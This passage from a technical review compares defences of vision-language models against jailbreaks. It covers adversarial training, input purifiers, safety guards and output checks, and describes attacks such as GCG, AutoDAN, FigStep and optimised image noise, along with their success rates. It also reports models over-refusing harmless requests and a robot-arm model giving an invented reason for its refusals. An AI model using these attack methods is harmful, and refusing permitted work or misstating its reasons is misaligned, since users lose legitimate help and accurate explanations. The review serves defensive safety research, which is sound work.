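The developers also compared two training targets for LLaVA, a fixed refusal template that opened with an apology and varied refusals that GPT-4 wrote for each question. The template gave a lower mean ASR, 0.8% against 5.4%, and stopped FigStep completely. But it reduced the LLaVA-Bench score to 50.5%, while the varied refusals left it at 57.7%. The model trained on the template often gave the same apology to legitimate questions.

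A fixed opening is easy to learn, which probably explains both results. The model only has to make one sentence more likely, and it can do that without learning much about which requests deserve it. A written refusal that mentions the subject of the request ties the answer more closely to the question. (The paper's discussion gives the 18% ASR on FigStep to the template, but its table gives it to the GPT-4 refusals.)

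Even with varied refusals, the model could learn another shortcut, which is to refuse whenever it detects noise or a strange suffix. In ProEAT's training, harmful questions always come with a noisy image and a strange suffix, and harmless questions come with neither. The model must have learned more than this shortcut, since it also refuses most attacks that contain neither. A developer should still test harmless questions with noisy pictures and garbled text, because a blurry scan of an electricity bill shouldn't trigger a refusal.

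In a small demonstration with a robotic arm, the trained model declined all three dangerous commands, which involved a mock bomb, a knife and a waste battery, while the original LLaVA tried to carry them out. But the reason the trained model gave each time was that it couldn't locate the objects or give their coordinates. The developers say it could still process legitimate commands. Since every pick-and-place task requires coordinates, an operator would want to know how many harmless commands it refused.

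### ProEAT's own adaptive tests

The developers then assumed an attacker who knows the defence and ran three attacks on LLaVA, with 100 attempts each. BAP alters the image and the text together, GCG optimises a text suffix, and AutoDAN evolves a more natural-sounding prompt.

| Attack | Original model | After ProEAT |
|---|---|---|
| BAP | 68% | 2% |
| GCG | 98% | 8% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 8% |

These reductions are large, and they are better evidence than the JailbreakV results because the attacks ran against the defended model instead of coming from a fixed list. An ASR of 8% on 100 attempts has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be above 10%.

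The tests are adaptive only in a limited sense. All three are existing attacks, and the model was trained against suffixes produced by one of them, GCG. An attacker targeting ProEAT specifically might look for attacks its training left out, such as role-play spread over several turns. Training also covered 520 AdvBench questions, so any adaptive test drawn from AdvBench would probably include requests the model was trained to refuse.

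### SafeMLLM: noise in place of either channel

ProEAT has to search over pixels and tokens, and both searches are slow. SafeMLLM avoids them by altering the vectors that enter the language model. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an image reaches the language model as vectors before the question, and a text suffix as vectors after it. Their training therefore puts eight freely adjustable vectors before a harmful question ($P^h$) and eight after it ($P^t$). The harmful examples contain no images.

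Each round has an attack and a defence. Let $c$ be a compliant opening to the harmful question $x$, such as a promise to give instructions, and $r$ a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both in varied styles. The attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the vectors over 40 steps to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log p(c\mid P^h,x,P^t)\;-\;\lambda\log S\big(\log p(c\mid P^h,x,P^t)-\log p(r\mid P^h,x,P^t)\big)$$

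where $S(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The first part makes the compliant opening likely. The second, the contrastive loss, makes it more likely than the refusal. An attack that only pushed the refusal's probability down could succeed by making the model write nonsense, which would be of no use as training material.

The defence then keeps the vectors fixed, swaps $c$ and $r$ in the formula and updates the model. Suppose the attack has reached a log-probability of −20 for the compliant opening and −23 for the refusal. The difference is 3, so the attacker's contrastive loss is only 0.05, close to its minimum of zero. For the defender, the difference is −3 and the loss is 3.05, which pushes the model strongly towards the refusal. A separate loss on ordinary questions about images preserves utility.

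SafeMLLM's training adjusts the fusion mechanism and the language model through LoRA. But the harmful examples contain no image, so the defence loss doesn't depend on the fusion mechanism's weights, and only the loss on ordinary questions changes them. SafeMLLM's protection against harmful images must therefore come almost entirely from the language model, which was given no harmful images during this training.

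### Six models and six attacks

Yin and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. ImgJP and VAA optimise image noise, GCG and AutoDAN attack through text alone, and FigStep and MM-SafetyBench put the harmful content in the image. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for the two LLaVA models. R2D2 and CAT are earlier methods that adversarially train only the language model. The researchers then reconnected the trained language model to the vision encoder.

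| Attack | None | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP (image noise) | 67.0% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| VAA (image noise) | 48.8% | 8.8% | 17.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG (text suffix) | 63.0% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN (reworded text) | 82.5% | 71.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 1.0% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 25.3% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

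Across all six models, SafeMLLM's average ASR was between 0% and 1.5% on every attack, compared with 16% to 81% without a defence.

VLGuard training stopped the two attacks that resemble its training data, but it didn't stop most of the attacks that used the model's gradients. On LLaVA-7B, ImgJP's ASR rose from 75% to 88% after VLGuard training. A low ASR on typographic images is therefore weak evidence that a model with public weights is robust.

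Tests of R2D2 and CAT provide a rare measurement of how well adversarial training on text transfers to images. CAT, which uses continuous noise in place of real tokens, reduced the success of the text attack GCG by 95%, of the noisy-image attack ImgJP by 90% and of FigStep by 60%. Dividing each image reduction by the GCG reduction gives a transfer ratio of 0.95 for ImgJP and 0.63 for FigStep. R2D2, which searches over real tokens, reduced the success of GCG by only 38%. Its transfer ratio was 0.90 for ImgJP but only 0.12 for FigStep.

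Both methods transferred better to optimised noise than to typographic images, probably because noise leaves the harmful question in the typed text, where the language model has learned to refuse it, while FigStep moves the question into the picture. But the ratios depend heavily on the text attack used for comparison. Replacing GCG with AutoDAN raises CAT's ratio for FigStep to 0.93, but only because CAT defends less well against AutoDAN.

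SafeMLLM stopped FigStep as well, although it too was trained on typed questions without images. This is some of the better evidence that training the language model can protect the image channel. It's less clear why SafeMLLM stopped FigStep when CAT didn't. SafeMLLM's ordinary training examples include images, which may have helped, as may its contrastive loss and varied refusals.

The white-box tests are weaker than they could be because ImgJP used one image and GCG used one suffix for all 100 test requests. An attacker with the weights could optimise a new image or suffix for each request, which would be a stronger attack.

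### Which parts of SafeMLLM matter

Yin and colleagues removed parts of the method and attacked the three 13-billion-parameter models with ImgJP. With the complete method, the attack success rate was 0% on all three.

| Part removed | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors before the question | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Vectors after the question | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Losses on the target answers | 8% | 20% | 0% |
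| Contrastive losses | 23% | 18% | 0% |

On InstructBLIP, the vectors that stand in for an image matter most and those that stand in for a suffix hardly matter, as one would expect against an image attack. Repeating the test with GCG would show whether the suffix vectors are needed against text attacks. On LLaVA, the choice of vectors made little difference, so either set would have been enough against this image attack. The researchers attribute this to the safety training of LLaVA's language model, Vicuna 1.5.

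The loss on ordinary questions was essential for two of the models. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's average quality score for answers about harmless images fell from 7.34 to 1.97 out of 10 for InstructBLIP and from 6.81 to 2.10 for MiniGPT-4. When trained without this loss, one of the two models refused to count the sinks in a bathroom, citing safety.

With all its loss terms, SafeMLLM preserved overall utility, with total MM-Vet scores changing by between −0.7 and +3.5 points across the six models. But scores on the part of MM-Vet that tests reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5 for InstructBLIP-7B and from 14.2 to 9.3 for MiniGPT-4-13B, and gains on other parts offset these drops in the total. Weaker reading could account for part of the perfect FigStep result on those two models, but not on LLaVA, which read text as well as before.

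Over-refusal seems most likely on harmless questions without an image, but neither MM-Vet nor the quality scores include any. In SafeMLLM's training, only the harmless requests come with images, much as in the text-only fine-tuning by Zong and colleagues, so a model could learn to treat any question without an image as harmful. A test such as XSTest would show whether it had.

### Comparing the two methods

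The clearest difference is cost. SafeMLLM replaces the 576 vectors of a LLaVA-1.5 image with eight. Yin and colleagues measured what this saves by running a version that optimises a real image:

| Model and method | Seconds per round | Memory | ASR, ImgJP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, real image | 84 | 33 GB | 5% |
| LLaVA-7B, SafeMLLM | 21 | 30 GB | 6% |
| LLaVA-13B, real image | 264 | 66 GB | 0% |
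| LLaVA-13B, SafeMLLM | 39 | 57 GB | 0% |

Training the 13-billion-parameter model for 250 rounds would take about 18 hours with real images and under 3 with SafeMLLM. The eight vectors protected the model just as well against an attack that uses real images. ProEAT's developers describe their training time as comparable to that of other defences, but ProEAT runs both of the searches that SafeMLLM avoids.

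SafeMLLM also needs less data. It uses 100 harmful questions and 500 ordinary image-question pairs, while ProEAT uses 520 harmful questions and samples from ordinary datasets of 80,000 or more examples.

The method that needs less compute doesn't guarantee that its noise resembles real attacks. Its free vectors can take values that no word or picture produces, which makes them more general than either, but eight vectors can't represent everything that 576 can. Adding vectors improved protection only up to a point, and protection got worse at 64. ProEAT trains on real pixels and tokens, so an attacker could send the inputs it trains on, but these are limited to the kinds that its two searches produce.

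SafeMLLM's design also assumes that the image comes before the text in the same sequence. This holds for LLaVA and InstructBLIP, only partly for Qwen3-VL's hybrid design, and not for gated cross-attention. Users of current models can also place several images between passages of text. ProEAT doesn't depend on the image's position, but it needs a projector or a similar component to train.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ProEAT lowered FigStep's attack success rate from 36% to 18%, and SafeMLLM lowered it from 40% to 0%. These results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different requests and judges. SafeMLLM's judge counted an answer as harmful only if it gave substantive content, so a bare promise to help would not have counted.

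One of ProEAT's experiments suggests that replacing text with vectors can weaken the defense. When its developers replaced the search for real suffixes with an attack on the embeddings, 41% of FigStep attacks succeeded on LLaVA, more than on the undefended model. Their FigStep results vary so much from table to table that this is a reason to test the substitution on each new model rather than avoid it.

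### Work since 2025

ProEAT was later renamed E2AT, and the paper under the new name claims an average lead of 34% over existing defences. In the ProEAT results, the method's mean ASR is 20 to 23 points below the average of the other defences, depending on the model. The two sets of results evidently differ, so developers shouldn't combine their figures. The security vendor Promptfoo repeats the E2AT paper's findings in *Image-Text Jailbreak*, an entry in its catalogue of weaknesses, but documents no independent reproduction.

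*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, the SafeMLLM paper, was published in 2026 at CVPR, a peer-reviewed computer-vision conference. This version describes the same method and number of attacks as the 2025 version, but its abstract mentions "multiple" models instead of six, so the final results may differ somewhat from the earlier ones.

Other work changes the model's design so that there is less noise to train against. In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks through images work because image features are continuous and safety training on text transfers poorly to images. Their model passes image features through vector quantisation, which replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed, learned list. A small change to the pixels then usually has no effect, because the nearest entry stays the same. This gives images a finite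 vocabulary, like text. Like a hardened encoder, however, quantisation alone would not stop a typographic image whose words remained legible.

ProEAT and SafeMLLM were both tested on models from 2023 and 2024, most of which already had weak refusals. To find out whether joint training is worth doing on a model like Qwen3-VL, a developer needs to compare one version trained to refuse harmful questions without any noise with three trained the same way but with noise in the images, the text or both. This comparison needs the same controls as a comparison of fine-tuning data. If the version without noise already resists typographic images and role-play, adversarial training is worthwhile only if it improves resistance to attackers who have the weights.

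## Screening inputs and outputs around an unchanged model

Developers who use a closed model through its provider's interface can't retrain it, harden its encoder or steer its activations. They can still alter or block a request before it reaches the model, or check the answer before the user sees it. Altering requests has produced some of the largest reported drops in ASR, but outside tests haven't always reproduced them. Checking the answer works the same way whether the attack came through text or an image, but it delays the reply.

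### Cleaning the request: BlueSuffix

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BlueSuffix*, pass each request through three components in order:

1. An image purifier adds random noise to the picture step by step, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. This tends to destroy an attacker's faint noise while leaving the picture looking almost the same.
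2. A text purifier, either GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B, rewrites the typed request in more detail without changing its meaning and adds a hint that it may be malicious.
3. A suffix generator, fine-tuned from the small language model GPT-2, reads the rewritten text and writes a short reminder to go after it.

Only the suffix generator needs training. It writes a suffix $s$ for a purified request, the VLM answers, and GPT-4o gives a reward $R$ of 1 for a harmless answer or 0 for a harmful one. Reinforcement learning then maximises

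$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\mid \hat x_T)}\big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where $\hat x_T$ is the rewritten text, $y$ the VLM's answer, $\pi$ the generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original GPT-2. The KL term discourages the generator from drifting into a single phrase that happens to earn the reward.

Zhao and colleagues describe the generator as the cross-modal part, although the image affects it only through the reward. Because the generator never receives the image, it can learn suffixes that help against image attacks on average but can't adapt a suffix to a particular image.

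The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of BAP, a joint image and text attack, with different parts of the defence in place. The attack images for Gemini were made using LLaVA.

| Components | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02% | 62.26% | 40.98% |
| Image purifier | 32.47% | 22.83% | 2.73% |
| Text purifier | 22.44% | 18.23% | 1.92% |
| Suffix generator | 22.63% | 16.70% | 1.78% |
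| Image and text purifiers | 18.19% | 14.94% | 1.85% |
| Image purifier and suffix generator | 19.77% | 14.28% | 1.46% |
| Text purifier and suffix generator | 15.42% | 14.11% | 1.35% |
| All three | 4.65% | 9.37% | 0.47% |

Adding the suffix generator to the two purifiers cut LLaVA's ASR by about three quarters, from 18.19% to 4.65%, and MiniGPT-4's by about a third. The text purifier contributed just as much, since LLaVA's ASR was 19.77% without it. On Gemini, the image purifier alone stopped most of the attacks, so the other parts could add little.

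The test favours the suffix generator because Zhao and colleagues trained it on BAP attacks covering all 13 topics of the same benchmark, MM-SafetyBench. But the generator also generalised to new requests. On RedTeam-2K, a separate benchmark, the full defence cut BAP's ASR on LLaVA from 80.20% to 7.05%.

As further evidence that the suffix uses both channels, Zhao and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the input and the answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they counted the suffix as part of the input. But adding to the input cannot lower mutual information, so a suffix that made no use of images could produce the same rise. A generator trained with the same reward on text-only requests would be a better comparison.

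### BlueSuffix in other hands

Zhao and colleagues report that with BlueSuffix, the attack success rate on LLaVA was zero for both ImgJP, an image-noise attack, and GCG, a text-suffix attack. Tang, Xin and colleagues tested the same defence on the same model in *SafetyReminder* (2026) and found success rates of 38.4% for ImgJP and 53.0% for GCG. Typographic images from FigStep succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% without a defence. In the ProEAT comparison, BlueSuffix stopped most FigStep attacks but not most text templates.

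The studies used different judges and perhaps different rewriting models, so it is hard to say which result is typical. The newer test's FigStep result is at least plausible, because an image purifier that doesn't visibly change a picture will leave its text legible.

The studies also disagree about how much ordinary use suffers. Zhao and colleagues found that LLaVA answered 78.0% of 500 harmless requests properly with BlueSuffix and 81.6% without it. However, they took the questions from a text benchmark and added pictures, so the test was unlikely to reveal damage to visual tasks. On the visual benchmark MM-Vet, Tang and colleagues found that LLaVA's score fell from 27.9 to 15.6 and Qwen2-VL's from 52.3 to 13.4. Qwen2-VL's refusal rate rose from 3.7% to 35.8%.

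Some of this damage could come from rewriting the question without seeing the picture it refers to. Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so a neutral replication would be useful. Developers should test BlueSuffix on their own visual tasks before relying on it.

### A safeguard for each channel: UniGuard

Instead of cleaning each request, Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UniGuard*, add the same protective noise to every image and the same protective text to every prompt. They find the noise $v$ with the method attackers use, but in reverse:

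$$v^*=\arg\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \log p(c_i\mid x_I'+v)$$

Here $x_I'$ is an image already optimised for an attack, and the $c_i$ are sentences from a small collection of harmful text. With the noise in place, the method searches for a string of tokens that makes those sentences even less likely. A simpler version replaces the string with a written instruction not to include harmful content.

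Optimising the safeguards requires access to a model's weights, but applying them doesn't. Oh and colleagues optimised both safeguards on LLaVA-1.5 and then applied them to other models, including the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, where they also lowered the attack success rate.

On LLaVA-1.5, attacks that combined optimised images with provocative text succeeded 81.61% of the time. Protective noise alone reduced the success rate to 53.67% with a noise limit of 32/255 and to 38.78% with a limit of 64/255. Optimised defensive text alone reduced it to 56.21%, and combining the noise and text reduced it to 25.17%.

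If the two safeguards worked independently, they would leave about 27% with the stronger noise or 37% with the weaker. The combined result therefore shows that protecting both channels helps, but not necessarily that the safeguards reinforce each other.

The optimised noise may also be more elaborate than necessary. The ASR was 39.03% with a slight blur and 37.70% with heavy image compression, about the same as with the stronger noise. With the noise in place, the written instruction did almost as well as the optimised text (25.69%), but it reduced accuracy on a visual question benchmark from 82.0% to 77.2%. The optimised text left accuracy at 81.8%. A developer could start with a blur and a written instruction, then test whether optimising either one helps.

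These ASRs are based on toxicity scores from Google's Perspective API, so polite instructions for building a weapon could pass as safe. Zhao and colleagues consider this scoring too lenient for judging jailbreaks.

### A warning inside the picture: Attack as Defense

In *Attack as Defense*, Li, Wang and Fang (2025) add to each incoming image a warning that the vision encoder can recognise. They optimise a patch until its CLIP embedding nearly matches that of a picture of a short written warning. They then lay the partly transparent patch over a quarter of the image at a random position. A system prompt tells the model to refuse dangerous requests if the image contains an instruction.

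This table shows the effects of the prompt and the patch separately. The typographic attacks combine text with a related picture, and their attack success rates are averages over eight clearly harmful categories.

| Attack and model | No defence | Prompt only | Prompt and patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typographic, LLaVA-1.5 | 56.7% | 30.7% | 12.6% |
| Typographic, Qwen2.5-VL | 55.3% | 15.5% | 6.2% |
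| Typographic, ShareGPT4V | 52.2% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Optimised noise, LLaVA-1.5 | 89.0% | 53.5% | 47.5% |
| Optimised noise, LLaVA-1.6 | 78.0% | 25.6% | 20.0% |
| Optimised noise, PaliGemma | 84.3% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

On LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, using the patch with the prompt cut the attack success rate (ASR) of typographic attacks to less than half of what it was with the prompt alone. The patch worked by making the prompt more effective. On a smaller test set, LLaVA-1.5's ASR was 75.0% with neither safeguard, 74.4% with the patch alone, 51.2% with the prompt alone, and 38.7% with both. If the two effects had been independent, the ASR with both would have been about 51%.

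The patch did much less against optimised noise, lowering LLaVA-1.5's ASR by only 6 points. One likely reason is the prompt's wording, since an image with only noise has no written instruction to trigger the refusal. The patch also leaves three quarters of the image uncovered, so much of the attacker's noise still reaches the encoder.

Results also depend on the model. LLaVA-1.6 ended at 20.0% with the same defence, mostly because it responded better to the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that warning signals from the image weaken on their way to the language model, but they base this on examples of failed answers, not on measurements. Their noise test used 16 prompts 25 times each, so the 47.5% estimate is less precise than one from 400 different prompts would be.

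Covering part of every image lowered LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 23.9, a loss of almost a quarter. In less clear-cut categories such as legal, financial and health advice, the defence reduced the average ASR only from 95.9% to 73.0%.

A prompt-based defence can stop jailbreaks in images only if the model applies typed instructions to what it finds there. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested this on commercial models with SAGE, a text defence delivered as a system message. SAGE protected Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 against encoded requests inside images, but largely failed to protect Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini.

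Providers can also change a model's behaviour without notice. In early 2026, the same study found undefended models safer when encoded content came in an image than when it came as text. By August the difference had disappeared, so developers need to repeat such tests after updates.

### Two input classifiers or one

Developers can use a guard model, a safety classifier like Llama Guard, to block harmful requests and pass the rest through unaltered. They can pair a text guard such as Qwen3Guard with an image guard such as *SafeVision* (2025) and block the request if either flags it, or they can use a single guard that reads the image and text together.

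Separate image and text guards are easy to replace one at a time, but they can't assess how the picture and the question relate. This is a serious weakness when attackers split a request between the two, and it also causes false alarms. For example, an image guard may block a photograph of a wound even if the user asks how to dress it. False alarms also add up across guards, so two guards that wrongly flag 2% and 3% of harmless requests could together block up to 5%.

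Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe a joint guard from NVIDIA with 4 billion parameters in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*. The guard can read a typed request, one image and the model's answer together. They measure detection by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Test | Nemotron 3.5 | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with images, F1 | 0.81 | 0.68 (Gemma 3 4B) |
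| Typed requests, F1 | 0.85 | 0.89 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Text answers, F1 | 0.83 | 0.86 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Harmless images flagged | 3.0% | 2.6% (Llama Guard 4) |
| Time to classify an image and text | 76 ms | 118 ms (Llama Guard 4) |

The joint guard was better with images, and the specialised text guard was slightly better with text. The models differ in size and training data, so this isn't a direct test of one guard against two. The results still suggest sending text-only requests to a text guard and everything else to a joint one.

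Guards that accept images can still judge them poorly. The strongest alternative to NVIDIA's guard on requests with images is Gemma 3 4B, the general-purpose model that NVIDIA fine-tuned to make that guard. *ProGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard models categorise unsafe content less accurately when it includes an image than when it is text alone.

Most of Nemotron's false alarms came from documents, which can look like private information. The 3.0% false-alarm rate is an average over three benchmarks, so the rate on documents is higher. Developers of a product that reads electricity bills should measure the rate on their own users' documents.

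Even if the guard wrongly blocks only 3% of harmless requests, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and the guard catches 80 of them. It would also block about 3,000 harmless requests, which would be roughly 97% of all the requests it blocks. A developer might therefore send flagged requests to a slower second check before refusing them.

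*SingGuard* (2026), a family of joint guards from Ant Group, builds the second check into the same model. In its hybrid mode, the guard first predicts "safe" or "unsafe" and computes its confidence from the probabilities of those two labels:

$$s(y_0)=\frac{p(y_0)}{p(\text{safe})+p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the guard keeps its first answer. Otherwise it compares the request with each rule in the developer's policy before deciding. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for safe and 0.2 for unsafe give a confidence of 0.75, so a threshold of 0.9 would trigger the slower check. Skipping that check saves time on easy cases but leaves confident mistakes uncorrected.

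Developers can change SingGuard's policy without retraining it. In tests with changing rules, its slow mode was 74.15% accurate, misjudging about one case in four, while Qwen3-VL-8B was 64.65% accurate. SingGuard's benchmark includes requests whose image and text are each harmless but together imply a harmful purpose. Separate guards for images and text could not be expected to catch these requests.

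Newer guards such as *OmniGuard* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also cover video and audio, and they write out reasons for their decisions. These reasons help people review the decisions, but Singh and colleagues found that reasoning made Nemotron slower without consistently improving its F1. They recommend direct classification where speed matters.

### Checking the answer

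A VLM answers in text whether the request arrives as text or as an image, so a guard that checks only the answer doesn't need to decode typographic images or detect optimised noise. It classifies the same harmful answer the same way in either case, so its robustness doesn't have to transfer between input channels.

The guard can still miss harmful answers. On the text benchmarks in the Nemotron comparison, even Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of only 0.86 when classifying answers. Llama Guard 4 missed about half of the unsafe answers in the human-labelled unlearning tests described earlier.

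Some answers are harmful only in context. "Yes, mix the two on the left" means little without the picture, so the guard may need to read the request too, and then it matters again whether the content arrives as text or as an image. Singh and colleagues note that few public benchmarks label answers to requests with images, which makes it hard to know how well guards handle such cases.

The delay depends on when the check happens. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the answer has 256 tokens. If the check waits for the complete answer, the user sees nothing for about five seconds. Checking every 16 tokens delays each piece by only a third of a second, plus the time for the check, but requires 16 checks. The user can also see the harmless-looking start of a harmful answer before there is enough text to recognise the harm.

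### Warnings that come too late

A model might be able to catch its own harmful answers without a separate guard. Tang and colleagues found that words expressing refusal or warning of danger appear mostly at the beginning and end of answers from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Jailbroken models often gave the harmful content first and then warned that it was illegal or dangerous, a pattern that Tang and colleagues call delayed safety awareness. Li and colleagues also saw LLaVA-1.5 produce prohibited content before refusing.

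A developer who streams answers can't rely on a warning the model adds at the end, because the user will already have read the harmful part. Holding back the full answer until it has been checked avoids this, but only if the check evaluates the content. A check that only searches for refusal phrases may find them in the closing warning and classify a harmful answer as a refusal.

SafetyReminder tries to draw out the warning earlier, without changing the model's weights:

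1. After every 16 tokens, temporarily add four trained vectors, a soft prompt, to the end of the text so far.
2. Apply a small classifier to the model's internal activations to estimate whether the request or answer is harmful.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, keep the soft prompt, which steers the model towards refusing. Otherwise, remove it and continue.

Across six kinds of harmful request and attack, average ASR fell from 76.1% to 5.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 50.0% to 4.7% on Qwen2-VL. Both models' MM-Vet scores barely changed, and their refusal rates on that benchmark rose by at most 1.4 points. Tang and colleagues trained the classifier only on text, so its success against image attacks is some evidence that signs of harm in the activations carry over from text to images. But they trained the soft prompt on requests with images, so the results for the full method don't show transfer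 from text alone.

More frequent checks caught more attacks but slowed the model down. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so it suits developers who run an open model but lack the resources to retrain it. Customers of a closed model need an external guard.

### Choosing by access, delay and false alarms

For most developers without access to the model's internals, a sensible starting point is one guard that checks images and their accompanying text together, and another that checks complete answers. The input guard saves the computation of answering obvious attacks, and the output guard can catch attacks whose inputs looked harmless. Both guards add false alarms, so developers should measure the combined rate. Cleaning or altering every request is harder to justify for products that depend on reading images accurately.

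| Defence | Access needed | Added delay | False alarms and loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueSuffix | Inputs only | An image clean-up and a text rewrite before each answer | In the outside test, MM-Vet fell by 12 to 39 points and Qwen2-VL refused 35.8% of its questions |
| UniGuard or Attack as Defense | Inputs only, plus an open model or encoder to prepare the additions | Little, since the additions are ready in advance | UniGuard cost 0.2 to 4.8 points on visual questions, and Attack as Defense 7.2 points on MM-Vet |
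| Joint input guard | Inputs only | 76 ms for an image and text with Nemotron 3.5 | Nemotron 3.5 flagged 3.0% of harmless images, and more among documents |
| Guard on the complete answer | Answers, and ideally the requests | The time to write the whole answer, plus one check | Needs measuring on harmless answers about sensitive subjects |
| Guard on a streamed answer | Answers as the model writes them | A short wait for each piece, plus repeated checks | Partial answers may be harder to judge |
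| SafetyReminder | The model's activations | A check every 16 tokens | Refusals on MM-Vet rose by 0.4 to 1.4 points |

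## Requests split across channels and attackers who adapt to the defence

A request can be harmful even when its image and text would each be harmless in another request. Separate image and text guards can't reliably block such a request, however accurate each guard is. How the channels combine also matters when attackers know the defence, because they can change the image and text together.

### Two harmless parts, one harmful pair

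Suppose a cooking assistant receives a picture of either a peanut cake or a fruit salad. With it comes a typed request for help serving the dish, either to a guest with a peanut allergy or to a guest with no allergies. Only one of the four pairings is dangerous:

| | Guest with a peanut allergy | Guest with no allergies |
|---|---|---|
| **Peanut cake** | Harmful | Harmless |
| **Fruit salad** | Harmless | Harmless |

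The example assumes that each part is harmless by itself. Most people can eat peanut cake, and people with allergies still need dessert ideas. A perfect image filter, one that blocks exactly the images that are harmful by themselves, therefore lets both pictures through, and a perfect text filter lets both requests through. The assistant then explains how to serve the cake to the allergic guest.

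Stricter filters only make a different mistake. Let $f(i)$ be 1 if the image filter blocks image $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $g(t)$ be the same for text $t$. The system blocks a request when either filter does:

$$\text{block}(i,t)=\max\big(f(i),\,g(t)\big)$$

No setting of the two filters gets all four pairings right, because to stop the dangerous one, the system must block either the cake or the allergy request. Blocking the cake also turns away the guest with no allergies, while blocking the allergy request also means refusing to help with the fruit salad.

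Blocking only when both filters raise a flag would solve this case, but it fails if the fruit salad is replaced with prawns and the second guest has a shellfish allergy. The cake is then dangerous only for the first guest, and the prawns only for the second. Suppose each filter gives a risk score, and the system becomes more likely to block as either score rises. If the cake scores at least as high as the prawns, a system that keeps the prawns from the second guest must also keep the cake from that guest, who could safely eat it. If the prawns score higher, a system that keeps the cake from the first guest must also keep the prawns from that guest, who could safely eat them.

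Scoring the picture and the text separately is therefore not enough. Some part of the system has to compare what the picture contains with what the text says. A joint guard can do this, and so can a text guard that reads a caption of the picture, as long as the caption mentions the peanuts. A guard that checks the answer needs the same information about the picture and the text.

In their survey, Li and colleagues classify attacks that depend on such combinations as fused safety risks. They also warn that defenders can no longer assume they know which channel an attacker has compromised. In the cake example, neither channel contains anything that a filter could remove.

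### SIUO: everyday pictures and ordinary questions

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark of 269 pairs of individually safe images and texts that become unsafe when combined. The pairs cover nine areas, including self-harm, privacy and dangerous behaviour such as flying a kite near power lines. Images had to come from social media or users' own cameras and could not contain added noise or explicit harmful content. The text could not contain violent or hateful language or openly encourage dangerous or illegal acts.

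People wrote 167 items. Some started from a risk and looked for a picture to fit it, while others started from an everyday picture and wrote a question that made it risky. For the other 102, the researchers sampled 2,000 images and had GPT-4o write questions about them. It produced 1,019, of which 964 passed a safety check on the text alone, and human reviewers kept about a tenth of those.

The content filters on Microsoft's and Google's interfaces rated about 95% of the items safe, which supports the claim that the parts look harmless. These filters would therefore have let nearly all of the requests through.

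Human judges rated 15 models on SIUO's human-written items. GPT-4V did best, answering 53.29% of them safely, and 13 models scored below 50%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones such as Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B also failed often on SIUO when Xiao and colleagues tested them without a defence.

The items GPT-4o helped write were easier for some models. Gemini 1.5 answered 74.51% of them safely, compared with 52.10% of the items people wrote. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about high scores on benchmarks that language models mostly wrote.

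SIUO also measures whether an answer is useful. Refusing to discuss the peanut cake would be safe, but it would be more useful to warn about the allergy and suggest another dessert. GPT-4o answered 50.90% of the human-written items safely, and 46.71% both safely and effectively.

The judge also needs to see the image. In *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which uses SIUO's scoring method, the judge receives the image, the request, the answer, a reference answer and a warning that describes the specific hazard. It can then check the answer against a known danger without having to discover that danger, which is the skill being tested. The scoring rule is lenient, however, because an answer counts as safe as long as it doesn't contradict the warning.

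### VLSBench and text that gives the picture away

Many older benchmarks pair a harmful picture with text that describes the same harm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. Given a judge $J$, an image $I$ and a text $T$, an unsafe pair has leakage if

$$J(T,I)=J(T)$$

so the judge reaches the same verdict without the picture. A model can refuse such requests by reading only the text, which makes text-only defences look better than they are.

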